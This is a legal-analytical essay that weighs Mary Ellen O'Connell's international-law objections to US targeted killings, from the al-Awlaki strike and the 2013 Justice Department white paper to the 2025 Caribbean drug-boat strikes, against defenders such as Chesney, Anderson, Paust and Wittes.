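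Her claim about Yemen was easier to contest in 2011 than after the 2002 strike. In 2012 Charles Schmitz, a Yemen specialist at Towson University who also criticised the strikes, told the Catholic magazine America of an "Al Qaeda insurgency" there and of the group's "success on the ground". An insurgency can meet O'Connell's own criteria for an armed conflict. If this one did, she would have to show that the United States was not a party to the conflict or that al-Awlaki was not taking part in it. She discusses neither point in her short statements.

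Much of the American debate concerned al-Awlaki's citizenship. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take a person's life without due process, the Fourth forbids unreasonable seizures, and Justice Department lawyers assumed that both protect a citizen abroad. A federal statute makes it a crime for one American to unlawfully kill another overseas. Foreigners in Yemen had a much weaker claim to these protections, so critics who had said little about earlier strikes could object to the strike on al-Awlaki.

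Citizenship does not affect O'Connell's argument. The right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights belongs to everyone, and the test of absolute necessity is the same regardless of a suspect's nationality. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor who defended the government, also told NBC News that he did not think citizenship mattered, but he concluded that the president could treat al-Awlaki like any other enemy combatant. O'Connell concludes that officials owed every suspect in Yemen the restraint that many Americans demanded only for al-Awlaki.

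In 2012, before the secret memorandum or a summary of it was public, O'Connell knew of it only from press reports. She wrote that it might contain a plausible argument under US law but would not contain one under international law. She was confident of this because, in her view, international law generally forbids killing with military force in conditions like those in Yemen, and no American statute can change that.

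### The white paper of February 2013

On 4 February 2013 NBC News published a Justice Department white paper that appeared to summarise the memorandum. Kaye (2013), in *International Law Issues in the Department of Justice White Paper*, notes that a draft is dated 8 November 2011, more than five weeks after al-Awlaki's death. Breitenbücher, in *U.S., Lethal Operations against Al-Qa'ida Leaders*, reproduces most of the text as a teaching case for law students.

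The department's lawyers considered only the killing of an American who is a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an associated force and is in a foreign country, away from active hostilities. They concluded that the government may lawfully kill him on three conditions. An informed, high-level official must have determined that he poses an imminent threat of violent attack against the United States. Capture must be infeasible, and the government must keep checking whether it becomes feasible. The operation must also follow law-of-war principles. They presented these conditions as sufficient and left open whether killing a citizen could be lawful under weaker ones.

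The lawyers defined imminence broadly, so that an official does not need "clear evidence that a specific attack" will happen in the immediate future. They reasoned that al-Qaeda's leaders plot continually, that the government may not know of every plot, and that a chance to strike may not come again. If a member has recently taken part in threatening activities and there is no evidence that he has given them up, his role in al-Qaeda's continuing campaign supports a finding that he is an imminent threat.

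The requirement that capture be infeasible is also easy to meet. Capture is infeasible if American forces cannot physically carry it out during the "relevant window of opportunity", or if the host country refuses to allow the operation. Undue risk to American personnel may count as well.

The lawyers wrote that they had found no authority requiring intense fighting in each new country to which an enemy moves its base. They would treat a strike as part of the existing conflict wherever al-Qaeda or an associated force had "a significant and organized presence" and planned attacks on Americans. Kaye observes that international law contains no such standard, although the lawyers drew on some of its principles by analogy. O'Connell would also object that the lawyers looked for a rule that forbids extending the conflict. She regards wartime killing as an exception and expects the government to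 produce a rule that permits it.

Her direct comment on the white paper was brief. NBC News quoted her as saying that people should be concerned when a president and his lawyers "make up their own interpretation of the law", and that Obama had done "a very, very dangerous thing". She did not discuss the definition of imminence there. O'Connell (2015) analyzes the whole policy at greater length in *International Law and Drone Attacks beyond Armed Conflict Zones*, arguing that no exception to the ban on force covers strikes outside the Afghan conflict.

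Two days after her remarks appeared, Anderson (2013) replied in *The US Government Position on Imminence and Active Self-Defense* to critics who accused the administration of stretching the meaning of "imminence." He wrote that American officials had held this view of imminence since at least the early 1980s. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, had called for an "active defense" against terrorism in 1984, and Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had defended the same policy in 1989.

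Anderson also thinks the policy makes strategic sense, because a government that must wait until the last moment lets terrorists choose the time and place of every attack and has to spread its forces across every possible target. He would let the government treat a group's plots as one continuing threat and attack the group itself.

This history is a good answer to the charge that Obama's lawyers invented their interpretation, but it does not make the interpretation correct. One government's repeated claim becomes international custom only if other states accept it, and Anderson has admitted that much of the world does not accept this one. American policy was also less consistent than he suggests. In July 2001, the US ambassador to Israel was still condemning Israel's targeted killings.

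### Imminence in self-defence and in policing

In the law on resort to force, imminence concerns an attack on a state. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before an armed attack has begun and, if so, how close the attack must be. O'Connell takes the strict position that the attack must at least be under way and that a state must be responsible for it. She admits that the International Court of Justice has not ruled on anticipatory self-defence, and she infers her rule from the Court's requirement that an attack be significant. The inference is doubtful, because how serious an attack must be is a separate question from how early the victim may respond.

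The white paper plainly fails her test. Its definition of an imminent threat does not require an attack in progress, or even a known plot. The paper also allows strikes in a state that is not responsible for the threat, if that state consents or is unable or unwilling to act. The definition would fail even a looser test that required a particular attack to be close at hand. The government's best reply is that it was already acting in self-defence against the attacks of 2001 and needed no new attack to justify each strike. O'Connell answers that those attacks gave it a right to use force against Afghanistan, and that this right ended in 2002.

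In policing, imminence concerns one person's threat to another's life. The UN's Basic Principles allow officers to fire at someone who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, but only when less extreme means are insufficient. O'Connell applies this standard to drones. *Written evidence from Christof Heyns, Dapo Akande, Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne & Thompson Chengeta*, which was submitted to the British Parliament, applies it too. It states that under human rights rules the target of a strike must pose an imminent threat to others, and that a government must explore the alternatives and show them to be inadequate.

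The white paper fails this test as well. A man who has plotted before and has not renounced plotting may be dangerous, but he is like the suspect in O'Connell's policeman example, who might help with a bombing in a week or a month. The condition about capture does not solve the problem, because a foreign government's refusal to allow an arrest may leave the United States unable to seize a suspect but does not put anyone's life in immediate danger. The lawyers would also have accepted some civilian deaths, which the law of armed conflict permits and police rules do not.

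The administration's lawyers did borrow from American police law when they discussed the Fourth Amendment, citing the Supreme Court's rule that officers may use deadly force to stop a dangerous suspect from escaping. The Basic Principles also mention escape, but even then they forbid intentional killing unless nothing else will protect life.

The lawyers may not have been trying to meet either of O'Connell's tests. Kaye reads their imminence condition as part of the constitutional question of due process, and notes that they did not address human rights law. The United States has long maintained that the human rights treaties it has joined do not apply outside its territory. If that is right, the Covenant did not protect al-Awlaki in Yemen. But Kaye adds that human rights treaty bodies do not widely share this view.

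Anderson himself found the white paper's use of imminence unpersuasive. He argued that once an armed conflict exists, a government may attack enemy fighters whether or not they pose an imminent threat. Because he thinks the government was already at war with al-Qaeda, as the white paper assumes, he sees no need for the condition under international law. O'Connell agrees that the condition does not decide whether a strike is lawful under international law, but she thinks that without an armed conflict the government needed a much stricter one.

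In May 2013 the White House published a policy for strikes outside areas of active hostilities that came closer to her standard. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt, and an assessment that no reasonable alternative to killing existed. It also required a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, without saying how soon an attack had to be. The rules were presidential policy, so later presidents could withdraw them.

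## Her disputes with scholars who defended the strikes

The scholars who defended the government relied on different theories. Some thought the war with al-Qaeda reached wherever its members went, while others thought the United States needed only a right of self-defence. O'Connell debated two of the defenders in October 2010: Kenneth Anderson at Washington University and, two weeks later in New York, Benjamin Wittes, a journalist who edits the national security site Lawfare. *Drones under International Law* (O'Connell, 2010) presents her side of the first debate. In Opinio Juris' *The Mary Ellen O’Connell and Benjamin Wittes Debate on Targeted Killing* (2010), Anderson described the second as "considerably more testy" than his own.

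### Whether a war follows the enemy

Robert Chesney (2011), a law professor at the University of Texas, asks in *Who May Be Killed?* whether the United States could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, who was still alive at the time. Chesney imagines American bombers in the Second World War finding a Japanese aircraft carrier in a part of the Pacific that had seen no fighting. Nobody would deny that the law of armed conflict governed an attack on it. He concludes that once an armed conflict exists, this law covers attacks by one side's forces on the other's wherever they meet. Anderson likewise wrote that the fight goes where the participants go.

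Chesney finds no treaty text that confines the law of armed conflict to zones of intense fighting. He also objects that a geographic limit would encourage armed groups to move their people to quiet countries, and would favour long, heavy attacks over single missiles, because heavy attacks more easily amount to an armed conflict. As evidence of state practice, he cites an American raid on a Syrian village near the Iraqi border in October 2008. The fighting there was too slight to count as an armed conflict by itself, yet he sees no sign that states think peacetime law governs such raids.

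The carrier example is less persuasive than these points. As Chesney himself explains, almost any deliberate use of force between two states starts an armed conflict, whereas a conflict with a non-state group requires intense violence. The United States and Japan were at war whether or not anyone was fighting near the carrier. With al-Qaeda, the intensity of the fighting determines whether an armed conflict exists, so O'Connell can reasonably ask where the fighting is.

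Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, raised a related problem in the comments on Opinio Juris' *Why the President’s Targeted Killings are Illegal (According to Professor O’Connell)*. John Dehn thought that a state may attack a group's fighters anywhere, but would not extend this to civilians who merely support them. In reply, Heller asked what rule lets a government treat all alleged al-Qaeda members as one force and attribute an attack by any of them to the rest.

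O'Connell submitted a declaration in the lawsuit brought by al-Awlaki's father. She accepted that wartime rules applied to al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, but argued that they could apply in Yemen only if there was an armed conflict there too. Chesney argues that there was one by early 2011. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula had claimed 49 attacks on Yemeni security forces and officials in the second half of 2010, and American forces had struck it at least four times since late 2009. The group had a leader, a deputy, a military chief and an oath of allegiance. But Bernard Haykel, an expert witness for al-Awlaki's father, described it as separate gangs without a common strategy. Chesney calls the evidence of organisation "strong yet contested".

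This argument is harder for O'Connell to answer because it is based on her own criteria. If the facts are right, her definition would have let Yemen fight the group under wartime rules. But Chesney also counts American air power as evidence of intensity, which is weaker evidence than the group's attacks on Yemeni soldiers because counting it could let a government create an armed conflict by bombing people.

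They also disagree about who must prove the facts. Chesney writes that, without the secret intelligence, nobody can say the government is wrong to treat the Yemeni group as part of al-Qaeda. O'Connell argued in 2002 that a state should have clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence. By that standard, the government has not made its case if it cannot show its evidence.

Christopher Ford (2009), in *Assessing the Bush-Obama doctrine of “global” counter-terror “war”*, attacked the first report of O'Connell's International Law Association committee, which she had summarised in a journal. Ford, a former State Department official, accused the committee of putting scholars' opinions above the conduct of states. He also argued that it should have compared the United States with Israel, South Africa and Rhodesia, which had attacked groups based abroad, rather than with El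 Salvador and Sri Lanka, which were fighting rebels at home. But these are poor precedents for a legal right, because the UN Security Council condemned South African and Rhodesian raids on neighbouring countries and Israeli attacks in Tunis.

Ford also saw a paradox in the view of some committee members that an armed conflict begins only when the victim strikes back. He asked what entitled the United States to attack Afghanistan if there was no conflict before October 2001. But Article 51 requires an armed attack, not an existing armed conflict, so O'Connell can consistently date the conflict from the American response.

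He raised a better question about borders, asking why the committee measured intensity country by country when, under that approach, a group could carry out one enormous attack in each of several countries without ever being in an armed conflict. The committee's final report did not resolve this because its members had done only preliminary research on geography.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

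On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing eleven people. The Trump administration said they were members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and were carrying drugs. By mid-November 21 such attacks had killed more than 80 people, according to Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025). The New York Times' *Pentagon’s Boat Bombings Are Illegal, Human Rights Panel Is Told* (2026) put the total by mid-March at 45 vessels and at least 157 deaths.

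The government has again invoked both armed conflict and self-defence. The Pentagon told Congress that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels and that the president had determined that their smugglers were "unlawful combatants", according to a CNN report carried by KION. The ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive* quotes the administration as also describing the cartels as armed groups whose actions "constitute an armed attack against the United States".

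The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the full argument in a secret opinion. Sources told The Intercept (2025) that the office's lawyers treat the drugs as lawful military targets because selling them earns money for the cartels. In a separate memorandum on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the office wrote that civilians take part in hostilities by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". An article in Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the lawyers cited no authority for this claim.

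O'Connell rejected the government's case within days, in an article that Salon republished as *US obliteration of Caribbean boat was a clear violation of international law* (2025). She wrote that an armed conflict requires organised armed groups to fight intensely for at least a day, and that "narco-terrorist" is not a category in international law. She considered the killings worse violations than those in Yemen because "they had links to no hostilities". She accepted that some armed groups fund their wars through drugs, but saw no evidence that this gang was one of them.

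The boat strikes fail her test. Some cartels may be organised well enough to count as armed groups, but they have not been fighting the United States. The number of deaths does not support the government's case either, because the people in the boats did not exchange fire with American forces.

Supporters of the strikes have tried to present the drug trade as an attack. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* that smugglers intend harm because they want to create addicts. Others have suggested classifying cocaine and fentanyl as chemical weapons. Intent to harm may make smuggling a worse crime, but it does not turn smuggling into fighting between armed groups.

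A person could accept Chesney's theory and still condemn these strikes. His theory concerns how far an existing war in Afghanistan extends, but the United States was not at war with the cartels. He also requires that no effective peaceful alternative exist. O'Connell notes that the Coast Guard already works with Caribbean governments under drug-interdiction agreements that protect suspects' rights. According to another analysis in Just Security, the boats, drugs and crews would not have been lawful targets even under the law of armed conflict.

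O'Connell traces the problem to 2002, when in her view the United States began ignoring the definition of armed conflict. The Trump administration uses much of the same legal vocabulary as its predecessors. This supports her concern that a government can apply the word "war" to almost any dangerous group if it does not have to point to any fighting. The shared vocabulary does not prove that the earlier strikes led to the administration's own strikes.

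### Self-defence against a non-state group

Anderson would justify some strikes as self-defence, without relying on an armed conflict. He would still hold the government to military standards of necessity and proportionality, and sometimes to stricter ones. Jordan Paust, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest case for this approach in *Self-Defense Targetings of Non-State Actors*. He argues that a state under attack by a non-state group may strike the group abroad, even if the state where the group is located neither controls it nor consents to the strike.

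Paust's best argument is the wording of Article 51, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" without saying that the attacker must be a state. He adds that the UN Charter's drafters used the word "state" elsewhere when they wanted to limit a rule. O'Connell's best answer is a 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, in which the International Court of Justice described Article 51 as covering an armed attack "by one State against another State". But Israel controlled the territory the attacks came from, so the opinion may not apply to attacks from abroad. Paust notes that O'Connell had made much the same point in 2005.

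Paust also relies on two historical cases. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a ship supplying rebels in Canada. The American government objected to how the British had acted, but accepted that a state could defend itself against such a group on a peaceful neighbour's soil. In 1916 American troops entered Mexico after Pancho Villa's raids. Both cases predate the UN Charter's ban on force, so they support his argument only if Article 51 preserved the older right of self-defence intact.

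The response to the September 2001 attacks is stronger evidence, because the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence the next day, before anyone had established that a state was responsible. O'Connell can reply that Afghanistan was responsible because of the Taliban's links with al-Qaeda. Paust doubts this because nobody has proved that the Taliban controlled the attacks. He considers the American war against the Taliban "highly problematic", although he thinks force against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan was lawful. O'Connell accepts looser evidence of a state's responsibility than Paust does, which lets her defend the invasion while still requiring that a state be responsible.

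Paust is right, as O'Connell acknowledges, that *Congo v. Uganda* left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. But he goes too far when he claims that the Court implicitly accepted such a right. The Court said the legality of Uganda's operations depended on Article 51, though that does not mean a claim of self-defence against a group would have succeeded.

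Paust warns that O'Connell's rule would create safe havens, since a group could attack from a country that does not control it and the victim could not respond there. In a 2002 article that Chesney quotes, O'Connell made an exception for a "failed or impotent state", accepting force against a group where the local state "cannot control the acts of groups on its territory". Chesney thinks this exception would cover Shabwa, the province where al-Awlaki was probably hiding. By 2010, after the judgment in *Congo v. Uganda*, O'Connell no longer accepted the exception.

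### "Unable or unwilling" since 2012

In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, tried to turn the broader view into usable rules by proposing sixteen principles on self-defence against non-state groups in the *American Journal of International Law*. They would normally require the territorial state's consent, but not if that state was colluding with the group or was unable or unwilling to restrain it. A government would need a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that one of these exceptions applied.

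O'Connell replied in the same journal in 2013. Her title, "Dangerous Departures", reflects her view that Bethlehem was departing from the law instead of clarifying it. On her reading of the UN Charter and the International Court of Justice, a state's failure to stop a group does not make that state responsible for an armed attack. A powerful government could also decide for itself that a weaker one had failed to stop a group. Bethlehem's requirement of an objective basis does not remove this danger, because a court or the Security Council will rarely review the decision before a strike.

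Elizabeth Wilmshurst and Michael Wood, both former Foreign Office lawyers, published a separate criticism. Their views were much closer to Bethlehem's than O'Connell's were. Both had helped draft the Chatham House principles on self-defence, quoted by Chesney, which already allowed force "as a last resort" against a terrorist group where the local state was unable or unwilling to control it. Wood had also served on O'Connell's committee, so it was possible to agree with her about armed conflict but not about self-defence.

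Some governments have since adopted the doctrine openly. In letters to the Security Council in 2014 and 2015, the United States, Turkey, Canada and Australia relied on Syria's inability or unwillingness to stop Islamic State. Germany and Belgium argued more narrowly that Syria had lost effective control of the territory the group held. But the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, has repeatedly opposed reinterpreting Article 51, and Mexico convened a meeting of Security Council members in 2021 to question the growing use of self-defence against non-state groups.

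O'Connell, Christian Tams and Dire Tladi each wrote a part of *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (2019). Tams argued that state practice had widened the right of self-defence to cover attacks by non-state groups, while O'Connell and Tladi defended a narrower reading.

The letters make it harder for O'Connell to dismiss the doctrine as an American invention, but they do not show that states generally accept it. They also concern a group that governed cities and territory, which is close to the exception she accepted in 2002 and very different from a single missile fired at a suspect in a country whose government is in control. After Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Qatar in September 2025, the members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strikes in a statement that did not name Israel. The statement contained no view on the doctrine, so it is only modest evidence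 that states reject this kind of strike.

### Whether consent makes a strike lawful

The United States may not need to claim self-defence if the state where it carries out a strike agrees to it. Chesney argues that a strike with that state's consent does not violate Article 2(4). He finds considerable evidence that Yemen consented. President Saleh allowed armed drones over the country after September 2001, and the *New York Times* reported that Yemen had approved each of at least four secret American attacks from late 2009. Chesney thinks secret consent is enough, because no treaty or settled custom requires a government to announce it. Bethlehem also accepted consent that was implied or that covered operations in general.

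O'Connell objects that secrecy makes consent hard to verify and lets the wrong people give it. She argues that Pakistan's army and intelligence services had apparently cooperated with the strikes, but that only the elected civilian government could consent for the state. Chesney calls this an important concern but says it does not apply to Yemen, where the president himself agreed.

Her main objection is that a government cannot authorise killings its own forces may not commit, even if the right official consents openly. She told Congress in April 2010 that states cannot "give consent to a right they do not have". This is a good argument, because the right to life belongs to the suspect and his government cannot waive it.

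Chesney agrees that Yemen's consent settles only whether the strike violated Yemen's sovereignty, not whether it violated al-Awlaki's rights. He and O'Connell therefore disagree less about consent than about whether there was an armed conflict in Yemen. There was probably none in 2002, so her argument refutes the claim that Saleh's agreement made that year's strike lawful. By 2011 Yemen may have been fighting an organised insurgency. If so, it could have attacked the insurgents under wartime rules and, even on O'Connell's view, invited the United States to help.

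### Wittes's serial-killer challenge

At the New York debate, Wittes asked O'Connell whether her theory made Barack Obama a serial killer. In *Is Barack Obama a Serial Killer?*, Wittes (2010) writes that he meant the question literally. In O'Connell's view, the president had ordered hundreds of killings outside any armed conflict, using CIA officers who had no combatant's privilege. Wittes saw no legal difference between such killings and Ted Bundy's murders. He thought Obama was plainly not a serial killer, so he concluded that something in her theory had to be wrong.

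O'Connell at first declined to answer and criticised him for "dabbling" in a serious subject. When he asked again, she said that American leaders and their lawyers had "been willing to engage in unlawful killing". Many of her colleagues had wanted to prosecute Bush's officials for torture, and she wanted to hold Obama to the same standard as Bush. She avoided the word "murder" because she reserved it for criminal prosecutions, in which the accused can make a defence. She did not expect any prosecutions and said her immediate aim was to stop future killings.

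Wittes's objection is mainly moral. It does not show that the strikes complied with the UN Charter or the right to life, though many people share his sense that a president acting on legal advice against suspected terrorists is different from Ted Bundy. A legal version of his objection would be that prosecutors and courts do not treat such strikes as crimes. O'Connell's comparison with torture is a fairly good reply to this, since a lack of prosecutions did not make torture lawful.

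A better legal answer would have been that a state can violate the right to life without any particular official being guilty of murder, because a murder conviction requires proof of that person's intent and allows defences. She explained why she avoided the word "murder" before a trial, but not whether Obama's conduct met the definition of the crime. Her 2012 argument made that question harder to avoid, because she listed the ban on murder as a peremptory norm. She also did not say how much moral blame officials deserve if they sincerely believe that a killing is lawful.

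Wittes (2011) raised the matter again in *Bobby is too Nice to Name Names* on 1 May 2011, as news of Osama bin Laden's death was breaking. He asked whether the strike, if a drone had carried it out, was unlawful and whether the CIA personnel involved were war criminals. The operation turned out to be a commando raid, which O'Connell praised. On her theory, a CIA officer who unlawfully kills someone where there is no war may be guilty of an ordinary crime, but not a war crime. WOLA, a research and advocacy group on Latin America, makes the same distinction about the boat strikes, which it calls extrajudicial executions.

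Critics of those strikes have been more willing than O'Connell to speak of murder. UN human rights experts said that governments may not "simply murder alleged drug traffickers", according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*, the group's legal director, Baher Azmy, calls the strikes "serial homicides". The group had relied on O'Connell's declaration in the al-Awlaki case, and in 2010 Wittes wanted to know whether it accepted what he thought her theory implied.
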